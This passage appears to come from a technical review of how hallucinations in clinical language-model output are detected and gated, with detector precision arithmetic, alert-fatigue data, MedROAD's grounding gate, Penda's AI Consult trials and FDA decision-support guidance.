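Self-checking significantly improved accuracy in three of the five models tested. Showing a model similar examples without asking it to look for errors helped little. GPT-4o marked the answers. Three medical students checked 100 of BioMistral's answers, but their agreement was only 0.287 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), mainly because one of them marked more strictly. Small improvements in accuracy are therefore somewhat uncertain.

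Self-checking can catch a detail that the model missed on first reading. In the warfarin case, it might be enough to have the model reread the record and ask it "what is wrong with this answer?" But if the model misses the drug again, it will keep the original answer, because self-checking uses no other source of evidence that could correct it.

### When the check itself fails

VeriFact treats the record as the truth, so it cannot find a prescription that nobody entered. Old entries can cause the opposite error, flagging a true statement. Suppose a doctor stopped a patient's warfarin months ago and recorded this in a new note, but staff had copied "takes warfarin" into several earlier ones. The software could retrieve the old notes and flag the correct statement "no anticoagulants". Chung and colleagues warn that errors can remain in older notes after doctors correct them. VeriFact can supply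 the date of each fact, but arranging the facts by date made its verdicts no more accurate than arranging them by relevance. The judge apparently made little use of the order of events, which it would need to determine that the warfarin had been stopped.

Retrieval can also miss an entry that is in the record. In CuraView, standard software had divided one patient's record into seven unconnected parts, with three separate entries for the patient. A search that began in one part could not reach a drug in another. After the developers corrected this and other faults in the graphs, the detection score rose from 0.553 to 0.791. CuraView still misses some contradictions when the text and the record use different names for the same condition, such as "adult-onset diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes mellitus".

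A judge can share the writer's mistakes even when it is given the right evidence. In the original VeriFact study, the same Llama model wrote the summaries and judged them. It could still catch careless errors, because the judging step presented the relevant facts beside each claim. But a model that lacks the knowledge to recognise an unusual brand name as an anticoagulant may write "no anticoagulants" and then approve that claim. If the judge shared the writer's misunderstanding in 30% of errors and missed 10% of the rest, it would miss 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 37% of all errors. A judge from a different model family may share fewer misunderstandings, but it may still share some because many models learn from similar text.

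Finally, a recommendation can be dangerous even when every claim is true. Suppose the model had written "The patient has fever and back pain. A biopsy can identify the germ. Arrange an urgent spinal biopsy." The record supports the first sentence and medical sources support the second. The third is an instruction, which VeriFact cannot check. Even a search of guidelines might return a passage that recommends a biopsy for suspected spinal infection. To catch the danger, the software must combine the warfarin entry with a rule about anticoagulants and procedures near the spinal cord. CuraView does not include such rules, and its developers list contraindications among the knowledge it lacks.

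### Why omissions are harder to catch

That last example leaves out the warfarin but contains no false statement. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact cannot detect omissions, because it evaluates only information in the text. The same limit applies to any check that begins with the model's claims.

Liao and colleagues give an example of an omission. When asked which drugs a patient received on discharge, the model answers "Metoprolol and lisinopril," but the correct answer also includes warfarin and atorvastatin. Both drugs in the answer are right, so a claim-by-claim check would find no error. The omission is visible only because the researchers had a complete answer for comparison.

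To find omissions, software has to work in the other direction, from the record to the text. The two checks correspond to different measures:

support = supported claims in the text ÷ all claims in the text

coverage = relevant facts in the text ÷ all relevant facts in the record

Software can list all the claims in a text automatically, but listing all the relevant facts in a record requires a judgement about what is relevant, which depends on the decision at hand. Mentioning the warfarin may matter little in a letter about a skin rash, but it is essential before a spinal biopsy. Summaries deliberately leave out most of the record. Llama's summaries in the VeriFact study had a median length of only 164 words, so a program that flagged every missing fact would mostly flag facts that were rightly left out.

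A narrower check is more practical. For each high-risk procedure, clinicians could write a short list of facts that any recommendation must address. For a spinal biopsy, the list would include anticoagulants. If the model recommended a biopsy without mentioning them, the software would search the complete medication list and hold the advice if it found warfarin. This check would work even if everything the model said was true, but it would catch only omissions of facts on the clinicians' list.

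## Stopping an error in time: thresholds, delay and false alarms

A detector that finds warfarin in the medication list only produces a score or a label. The gate then determines what happens to the claim "no anticoagulants" and to the biopsy advice that depends on it. Errors reach the patient if the gate stops too little, but if it stops too much, good advice arrives late and clinicians learn to click past the warnings.

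### What a gate can do with a flagged statement

| Action | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The error reaches the clinician | Nothing is lost |
| Warn | The clinician may correct the error or dismiss the warning | The clinician loses a few seconds and some trust in the next warning |
| Repair | The clinician sees a corrected answer, slightly later | The software may replace a true statement with a false one |
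| Hold for review | A second person corrects the answer before anyone uses it | Correct advice waits in a queue |
| Block | Nobody acts on the error, but the clinician gets no answer | The clinician loses correct advice |
| Fall back to a template | A fixed text with values from the record replaces the answer | The clinician loses details that only the free text contained |

*MedMMV* (2025), a system of several medical agents, lists a similar range of actions in its detector's prompt: accept, accept with caution, four kinds of revision and two kinds of rejection. The language model that looks for errors also recommends the action. This is flexible, but the same wrong dose could lead to a revision on one run and a rejection on the next. A hospital could instead apply a fixed rule to the model's ratings of severity and confidence.

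Removing only the flagged sentence is risky because it can turn a false statement into an omission. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% in summaries of stroke procedures, with vessels placed on the wrong side of the brain among the most common errors. It suggests giving each statement a confidence score and flagging or suppressing those below a threshold. But if the software suppressed the false statement "no anticoagulants" and released the rest, the doctor would see a recommendation for a biopsy with no mention of anticoagulants, and would lose the only visible clue to the error.

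Repair has a similar problem. Changing the sentence to "takes warfarin" leaves the biopsy advice in place, so the model has to rewrite the whole answer and the detector has to check the new version, which may contain a different error. A gate therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, after which it holds the answer or uses a template.

A template is safest when ordinary software fills it in. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) uses a program, not its language model, to calculate values such as wound measurements and laboratory trends from the patient's record. For the patient on warfarin, a template could read "Spinal infection possible. Current anticoagulants: warfarin. Discuss with the spinal team before any procedure." This gives less information than a good free-text answer, but a clinician could approve the wording in advance.

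### How many flags are right

Suppose a hospital's model writes 10,000 statements, of which 2% are false. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 180 of the 200 false statements and misses 20. It also flags 10% of the 9,800 true ones, or 980. The share of flags that are right is:

180 ÷ (180 + 980) ≈ 15.5%

The detector judges nine statements in ten correctly, but more than five in six of its flags are false alarms. Raising specificity to 99% reduces the false alarms to 98, and about 65% of the flags are then correct.

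The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how two of the detectors tested so far would perform. Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probe found 71% of hallucinated entities at a 10% false-positive rate, and the CHECK classifier found 66% of hallucinations at a 4% false-positive rate.

| Detector | False statements caught, of 200 | True statements flagged, of 9,800 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
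| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 142 | 980 | 13% |
| CHECK classifier | 132 | 392 | 25% |

The last two rows optimistically assume that the detectors would do as well on this hospital's text as they did in their tests.

When a language model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the detector's flags are false alarms. If only 0.5% of statements were false, the first detector would catch 45 errors and still flag 995 true statements, so about 4% of its flags would be right. A hospital that upgrades its model without improving the detector will therefore see fewer errors but have less reason to trust each warning.

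Doctors read notes, not single statements. If flags are independent, the chance that an error-free note of 30 statements draws at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.90³⁰ ≈ 96% at 90% specificity

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% at 99% specificity

To keep this below 5%, specificity would have to exceed 99.8%. In practice, flags probably cluster, because an unusual drug name may trigger several in the same note. More notes would then have no flags, but the rest would have more flags each.

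Reviewing the flags by hand takes time too. VeriFact's clinicians needed 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, reviewing the 1,160 flags from the first detector would take 46 hours, for about 333 notes. Reviewing the 278 flags at 99% specificity would take 11 hours.

A second check can remove many false alarms before anyone sees them. Suppose a fast probe screens all 10,000 statements, and a slower comparison with the record examines only the 1,160 it flags. If the second check also has 90% sensitivity and specificity and makes its errors independently, 162 correct flags and 98 false ones remain, so 62% are correct. However, the second check misses 18 errors that the probe caught. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* applies a related idea to existing alerts by checking whether the patient has received the drug before, since a patient who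 has tolerated a drug may not need an allergy warning about it.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Lowering the threshold catches more errors and produces more false alarms. The right balance depends on how much each costs. Let p be the probability that a statement is false, M the cost of missing an error, and A the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the statement has an expected cost of p · M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · A. Flagging is cheaper when:

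p > A ÷ (A + M)

Suppose missing a drug-dose error is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold for flagging is then 1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 1%. If missing a wording error, such as "patient report pain", is only a quarter as harmful as an interruption, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 80%. A statement with a 5% chance of being wrong should therefore be flagged if it gives a dose, but released if the only concern is its grammar.

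If 2% of dose statements are false on average, a typical one's probability of being false is already above the 1% threshold, so the gate should flag it unless the detector has good evidence that it is correct. It makes more sense to compare every dose with the prescription than to wait for a sign of uncertainty.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on the action. A mistaken warning takes seconds, while a mistaken block can delay treatment. But a warning may fail even when it is right. Suppose clinicians act on 54% of correct warnings, a missed dose error costs 99, a false warning costs 1 and a false block costs 20. Warning is better than releasing when:

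p · 0.54 · 99 > (1 − p) · 1, so p > 1.8%

Blocking is better than warning when the extra errors it stops outweigh its extra cost:

p · 0.46 · 99 > (1 − p) · 19, so p > about 30%

The gate would release a dose below 1.8%, warn between 1.8% and 30%, and block above 30%. The costs are invented, but a hospital could replace them with its own and get a rule that anyone can inspect.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that among statements with a score of 5%, about 5% are false. Semantic entropy is not a probability, and a probe's output may be too high or too low. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) gives a cautionary example from a system that predicts deterioration in cardiac intensive care. Its threshold had been a constant of 0.72 that nobody had derived from data, and at that setting it detected only 4.3% of the five-minute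 periods that preceded a deterioration.

Boulanger then used the same rule, assuming that a missed event is five times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 0.17. He calls the ratio illustrative and knows of no measured value for it. He also applied the system, without adjustment, to patients admitted in later years. It ranked them by risk as well as before, but its probabilities were now off by an average of 1.9 percentage points. An error of that size could make a threshold of 1% useless, though it would matter little at 80%.

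### How often clinicians override warnings

Hospitals have long used one kind of real-time check, the medication alert that appears when a doctor prescribes. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a December 2025 review, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* attributes high override rates to alerts of little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. In 2023, one record system displayed 850,672 medication-related alerts and staff overrode 98% of them, according to *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*.

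Override rates can be high even when clinicians are paying attention. If only 15.5% of flags are right, a doctor who judged every flag correctly would override 84.5%, close to the median for drug-interaction alerts. Alert fatigue begins when the doctor dismisses the correct flags too. To tell these cases apart, someone has to judge whether each override was appropriate.

The review also describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later check classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant, leaving about four significant alerts per admission. The hospital withdrew the system and introduced more selective criteria, which reduced alerts by 75%. Clinicians accepted the new version more readily.

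Clinicians do respond to useful alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients who break them down slowly for genetic reasons. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024. They accepted only 40% of alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before, while the published counts imply a rate of 96% for other patients. Clinicians seem to have discounted the warning when the patient's history appeared to contradict it, though the study cannot show how often they were right.

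How strongly an alert blocks an action matters at least as much as the alert's content. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results for three levels of alert at a specialist hospital.

| Alert level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

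Reminders made up 42% of all alerts and had almost no effect. However, the hospital assigned levels by type of problem, so part of the difference between levels may reflect how serious the problems were. The study recommends reminders for low-risk categories and the mandatory level for contraindications, which would include a spinal biopsy in a patient on warfarin. If clinicians reacted to hallucination warnings as they did to this hospital's middle level, they would correct only about 98 of the 180 errors that the detector caught.

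Combining related alerts also reduces their number. At a threshold that detected about 90% of the periods before a deterioration, Boulanger's system would have produced 21.2 alerts per patient per day. Grouping repeated alerts from the same episode reduced this to 2.1 without changing the predictions. In the warfarin case, a gate could attach one warning to "no anticoagulants" and list the two later steps that depend on it, instead of showing three separate warnings.

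### Where to put the check

During streaming, the software checks the text while the model is still writing it. A probe can score each token immediately, but the software can compare a claim with the record only when the claim is complete. If the display shows words as they are written, the doctor may read "no anticoagulants, proceed with biopsy" a second before the flag arrives. To prevent this, the software can hold each sentence until it has been checked. The doctor will hardly notice the delay if a check takes less time than the model needs to write the next sentence. But the software cannot determine during streaming whether the model will correct itself two sentences later, and it cannot identify an omission until the answer is complete.

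**After the full answer**, the software can examine how the statements fit together, withhold advice that rests on a false premise and look for missing facts. The doctor has to wait for both the answer and the check. Checking 30 statements one after another, at two seconds each, would take a minute. Checking them all in parallel may bring the wait close to two seconds, but would take more computing power.

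**At signing**, the software checks the order the doctor is about to place. There are far fewer orders than statements, and an order for a spinal biopsy is a structured entry that a fixed rule can compare with the medication list. The check works whether the mistake came from the model, a colleague or the doctor. But it comes last, after the doctor has made a decision and may have explained it to the patient.

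A check at signing can stop a dangerous order, but it can miss harmful omissions. If a summary wrongly records a drug as given, the receiving team may not prescribe it, so there is no order to sign. The check also comes too late if doctors act on advice in a conversation or at the bedside before anyone enters it in the record. A hospital that relies on language models for urgent advice would therefore need an earlier check too.

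The acceptable delay depends on the action. Suppose an emergency team allows 15 seconds for a recommendation, the model takes 6 seconds to answer and the check takes 2. An answer that passes the check arrives after 8 seconds. If the first answer fails, generating and checking another would bring the total to 16 seconds, which is over the limit, so the gate would have to show a warning or a template instead. For a biopsy that takes an hour to arrange, the hospital could allow several attempts.

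### A bedside system that traces every number

Boulanger's system, MedROAD V3, includes a working gate. The system receives measurements through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, and recalculates each patient's risk of deterioration every five minutes. If the risk passes the threshold, it sends the score and the five factors that most influenced it to Claude, which writes a three-sentence alert for the patient's chart.

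Before the alert reaches the chart, a program extracts each number from it and looks for a matching value in the input, allowing for rounding. The grounding score is:

grounding score = numbers that match the input ÷ all numbers in the alert

If the score is below 0.90, the gate discards the text and fills in a fixed template with the risk score and the two strongest factors. It does the same if the text is not exactly three sentences long, refers to the system as AI, or contains a demographic description. The gate also uses the template when the language model is unavailable.

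The 0.90 limit allows one unmatched number in ten. Boulanger intends this to let through an incidental figure while stopping an invented laboratory value, but the program cannot distinguish between the two. A single mismatch is enough to reject any text with fewer than ten numbers, which probably includes most three-sentence alerts.

Boulanger tested the gate on 180 alerts generated from old intensive-care records. It accepted 173 and wrongly rejected the other seven. Four of the rejected alerts contained "white blood cell count", and the program treated "white" as a description of the patient's race. The other three contained "within the next 12 h", which is the period the risk score covers, but the developers had not included it among the permitted values. Two earlier false rejections had similar causes. Boulanger has corrected these faults and reports that every rejection on real output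 so far has been false.

The test therefore gives no evidence that the gate can catch a hallucination. There may have been no invented numbers to catch, and no clinician reviewed the 173 accepted texts. Planting wrong values in a sample of alerts would have shown how many of them the gate catches.

By design, the gate also ignores errors that involve no numbers. It would pass a false statement such as "No anticoagulants". Boulanger acknowledges that it would also pass an unsafe recommendation based on correctly copied values. The gate could not detect a non-numerical error already in the input, where the software labelled any change in certain blood tests as "rising", even when the value had fallen.

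In a worked example, the fallback template also contained an error. It listed a change in blood pressure as a main reason for the high risk, although that change had lowered the score. Claude had correctly left it out. A gate that replaced Claude's text with the template would have introduced the error, so developers have to test the fallback as carefully as the model.

The problem most relevant to the patient on warfarin is a conflict within the design. The specification calls for a fourth sentence in the alert when the patient's drugs interact, such as amiodarone (a heart-rhythm drug) with warfarin. But the gate accepts only three sentences, so it would replace that alert with a template that omits the warning. This could not happen in the test because the tested version did not send the medication list to the model. Boulanger notes that the developers must resolve the conflict before adding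 the feature.

### Where the fall from 10% to 3% comes from

Boulanger also cites a much more impressive result for the previous version, MedROAD V2, in which compulsory web searches to verify clinical content reduced hallucinations from about 10% to about 3%, while responses took three to five times as long. The figures come from his earlier article about the system he developed, *MedROAD V2* (*AI Med.*, 2026), so they are not an independent finding.

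That article also reports that two physicians assessed 50 cases and found that 89% of the system's citations were accurate, 7% had minor errors and 4% were hallucinated or incorrect. Boulanger does not say that the fall from 10% to 3% was measured on those 50 cases. Three per cent of 50 would be one and a half cases, so the rates probably refer to something smaller than a case or come from another sample.

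The improvement also varied by type of error. Searching reduced fabricated citations by 85–95% but drug-dosing errors by only 50–60%. Without searches, the rate of dosing errors was 15–25%. If the reduction applies to that rate, 6–12.5% would remain, well above the overall figure of 3%. The types of error must have different denominators, and a hospital interested in doses should not rely on the overall figure.

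MedROAD V3 does not search the web, and Boulanger warns against assuming that it has the lower rate. It produces no citations, so it cannot fabricate them, but it has no equivalent protection for its recommendations.

Boulanger estimates that V3 takes about 1.8 seconds to generate an alert, and that the rest of the process takes about 0.09 seconds once the data arrive. If a similar search made generation three to five times slower, the alert would take 5 to 9 seconds, and a reasoning model that normally needs 5 to 10 seconds per response would take 15 to 50 seconds. Either delay is trivial for a discharge summary, but 50 seconds is a long time during a cardiac arrest.

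### When the detector fails

The gate needs a rule, set in advance, for what to do if the detector stops responding. It can "fail open" and release unchecked text, or "fail closed" and hold everything, but neither suits every case. An unchecked summary of a routine visit may be acceptable if it is clearly labelled "not checked". Advice to do a spinal biopsy should wait until a person has looked at the medication list. In an emergency, the software could show the relevant entries from the record without the model's advice, so that the team still has some information.

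Silent failures are more dangerous because the gate appears to work. When Boulanger connected MedROAD V3 to OpenEMR, an open-source record system, some requests used an option that OpenEMR did not support. OpenEMR returned an empty result instead of an error, as it would for a patient with no data. A detector that received an empty medication list this way could conclude that "no anticoagulants" was correct. It should distinguish a list that contains no anticoagulants from a list that never arrived, and count only the first as support for the statement.

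Units caused a similar problem because OpenEMR supplied body weight in pounds, while the software expected kilograms. A weight of 172 pounds is 78 kg, but 172 kg is also a possible weight, so nothing looked wrong. A gate that used this figure to check a weight-based dose could approve more than twice the correct amount. Boulanger's software now converts units and treats a value with an unknown unit as missing.

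Detectors can also fire when they should not. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists alerts with design faults. One, meant to remind hospital doctors to verify a new patient's home medications, also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another, about suicide risk, relied on old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for the current admission. Unusually high override rates can help identify such alerts. To find missed errors, a hospital could regularly send the detector test notes containing known false statements, and repeat the tests after each update to the model or the record system.

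### Why a passed check can lower a clinician's guard

In the example of 10,000 statements, the first detector leaves 8,840 unflagged, of which 20 are false. This is about one in 440, compared with one in 50 before the check. A doctor can reasonably trust these statements more, but it would be dangerous to stop checking them.

Suppose a doctor who reads carefully finds half of all errors. Without a detector, 100 of the 200 false statements get through. With the 90% detector, only 20 get through even if the doctor stops looking. But if the doctor stops looking because of a detector that finds only 40%, 120 get through, which is worse for the patient than having no detector. Any loss of the doctor's attention also increases the risk from errors the detector cannot find, such as omissions when it checks only what the model wrote.

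*Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence*, a 2026 opinion article, discusses the medical search tool OpenEvidence and argues that a tool which seems more clinical and more reliable can change when doctors verify an answer and how readily they trust it. The article offers no measurements, but the trials of automation bias show that doctors do accept wrong advice from software they have reason to trust.

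The wording of the result can limit this effect. A green tick or "verified" suggests that the whole answer is safe, whereas "All numbers match the record; drug interactions not checked" shows the doctor what still needs attention. Boulanger's software includes a test confirming that a text with correct numbers but an unsafe conclusion gets a perfect grounding score, so that developers do not mistake the score for a guarantee of safety. Doctors need the same information next to the alert.

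## Use in live care and what regulators require

Most of the detectors and gates described so far have run only on exam questions or stored records. In two systems, checking is part of daily work. Nurses in three Taiwanese hospitals check notes that a language model has drafted, while clinicians in Nairobi write their own notes and a language model checks them.

### Handover notes that nurses must confirm

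At the end of a shift, nurses write a handover note about each patient for the colleagues who take over. In October 2024, Taipei Medical University added Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to the nursing software of its three hospitals. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result. When a nurse selects a patient, the software collects data from the hospital's record systems and sends it to the model, with a separate prompt for each section of the note. All the prompts forbid the model to add values or make inferences of its own. The nurse reads the draft, corrects it and clicks "Confirm".

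During testing, the model sometimes gave an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team tightened the prompts and required the nurse to confirm the output, but considered the remaining risk for vital signs "clinically unacceptable". The software now displays the measured values without passing them through the model.

This prevents the error, so the software doesn't need to detect it or set a threshold. For the patient on warfarin, the software could likewise display the medication list directly from the record. The Taiwanese team reports this change only for vital signs, although its prompts also had the model copy blood glucose and laboratory values, where an invented number could be just as dangerous.

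Nurses revised between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month, so they evidently did not just click "Confirm". The team did not classify the edits, so a revision could be a corrected hallucination or a reworded sentence. An unrevised draft may have been correct, or the nurse may not have read it closely. Some of the counts also look wrong. At one hospital, the number of revised notes was identical in October and November on all three shifts, although the total number of notes changed.

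The average time per note fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes in September to 1.2–2.5 minutes in the following three months. These averages imply a saving of about two minutes, but the team's statistical model estimates only 63 seconds, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper also reports separate times for the model's drafting and the nurse's review, with drafting taking about 13% of the total in every hospital, shift and month. Measured times would be unlikely to keep such a constant ratio, so the team probably used a formula to split the total. The study therefore cannot show how long nurses spent checking. It also did not measure how many errors remained in the confirmed notes.

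### How AI Consult follows a consultation

AI Consult is a tool for Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most Penda clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports how Penda and OpenAI tested the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, so the results are the developers' own.

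Clinicians had to click a button to get advice in the first version, but the version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. When a clinician moves on from a completed field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, the software sends the documentation so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
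|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell that the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

Even a red alert does not block anything. After acknowledging it, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Checking an order only at signing has the same weakness. In testing, the check also sometimes ran too early. Acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the next, half-written section, which could produce another red alert.

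The team set the thresholds through definitions and examples in the prompt rather than calibrated probabilities. Early versions gave so many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history that the team relaxed the rule, though missing vital signs remained a reason for a red alert. The team later added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting in case a warning was still coming.

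Speed became a problem only in live use, when many clinics queried the model at once. Penda rewrote the software so that the average response took less than three seconds. It also chose GPT-4o over a reasoning model, which might have handled difficult cases better, because a late warning was of little use.

### What changed in the clinics

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently in "shadow mode", so the team knew which warnings those clinicians would have received. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

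| Type of error | Relative reduction, first month | Relative reduction, main period | Error rate when the last colour was green | Error rate when it was red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 14.5% | 33.3% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 30.7% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 33.6% | 68.1% |

All four reductions in the main period were statistically significant. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 12.7% relative reduction, this implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

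In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as without it. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop.

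The last two columns show that a green verdict from AI Consult is not reliable. The physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where its last verdict on treatment was green. For the choice of tests, the colour did not help predict whether they would find an error. Some of these findings may reflect disagreement about what counts as an error, since agreement between two physicians was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

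The improvement may also be partly in the notes rather than the care. The physicians judged written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. These clinicians spent more time on each visit, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

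Two patients in the safety reports died. One was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group, where the software ran silently. It had produced several red alerts, but the clinician could not see them. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels, whose clinician had AI Consult. The model recommended oxygen, but the infant died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

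### The later trial

A research team led from Kenya and funded by the Gates Foundation then tested whether patients benefited. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The trial was more independent than the first study, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. It was not completely independent, because OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

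The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

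Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure is adjusted, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. In the same report, Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

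The quality of the notes did improve. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and those with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the trial did not reproduce the earlier finding that visits with AI Consult ran more than three minutes longer.

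The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4% of cases.

Clinicians often failed to act on these alerts, even though the alerts were far better than the flags in the earlier example, only 15.5% of which were right. The comparison is rough because an alert can give sound advice even when the clinician has made no error. The audit covered only red alerts, so it could not show how many serious errors AI Consult missed.

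### Who catches AI Consult's own errors?

AI Consult intercepts clinicians' errors, but no second detector checks its own advice before the clinician sees it. In a separate study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues examined that advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from mid-2024 in which clinicians had used the first version of the tool.

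They found hallucinations in 50 consultations (3.4%). In one, the model read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another, it treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is not unusual at Nairobi's altitude.

Potentially harmful recommendations were more common than hallucinations, occurring in 115 consultations (7.8%). At least 65 of these consultations therefore had no hallucination as the reviewers defined it, so even a perfect hallucination detector would have missed more than half of the potentially harmful advice. Inappropriate drugs were the most frequent problem, followed by the omission of an important alternative diagnosis.

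In 67 of the 115 cases, the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. By comparison, the tool reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 consultations. The 67 cases may overstate the model's influence, because where both the advice and the final notes missed a diagnosis, the clinician might have missed it anyway. The team found no patients harmed as a result of the advice, but a person or another system still needs to check what the tool recommends.

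Much of what Penda learned would apply to a detector that checks a model's draft. The developers would have to decide when to run the check, keep it fast, reserve interruptions for serious problems and measure whether clinicians act on warnings. Shadow mode would be especially useful because it would let a hospital run a new detector silently and count its false alarms before any clinician sees one.

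The reductions in errors with AI Consult do not apply to model-generated drafts. A clinician using AI Consult has examined the patient and written down an opinion before the model comments, whereas someone reading a generated draft starts from the model's opinion.

VeriFact and CuraView are closer to what the spine surgeons proposed, but their published results, like those of MedROAD's gate, come from stored records. These results cannot show what would happen if clinicians had to respond to the flags during a shift.

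### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision support from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The agency explains them in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is. To qualify for the exemption, the software must:

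- not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings
- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline
- support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement
- enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A model that works from a radiologist's written report can meet the first condition, but one that analyses the spinal scan itself cannot. Failing even one condition does not make software illegal, but it allows the FDA to regulate the software as a device, and the manufacturer may then need clearance or approval before selling it.

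The fourth condition matters most for a reasoning display. According to a summary by the CITI Program, which provides research training, the software or its labelling should explain in plain language who it is for and what data it needs. It should also describe how the developers built and tested the algorithm, how well it performed and its known limitations. The output should flag missing or unusual patient data.

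A displayed reasoning chain would probably not meet this condition by itself. It contains none of the information about testing, and if the chain is unfaithful, it does not show the actual basis of the recommendation. A step that says only "No anticoagulants" also gives the doctor no evidence to review. A better display would put the medication list and the relevant guideline beside that step, and describe how the model performed on similar patients. This could support independent review even if nobody can fully trace how the model reached its answer. The FDA might accept it for a decision that can wait, but the revision offers little guidance on this. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists AI among the subjects the revision does not address.

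### Time-critical decisions

The exemption is least likely to apply in the urgent cases where doctors might most want help. The FDA says clinicians making a critical, time-sensitive decision generally lack the time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions generally fails the fourth condition, however good its display is. In one example from the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that uses ordinary clinical data to estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but one that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device.

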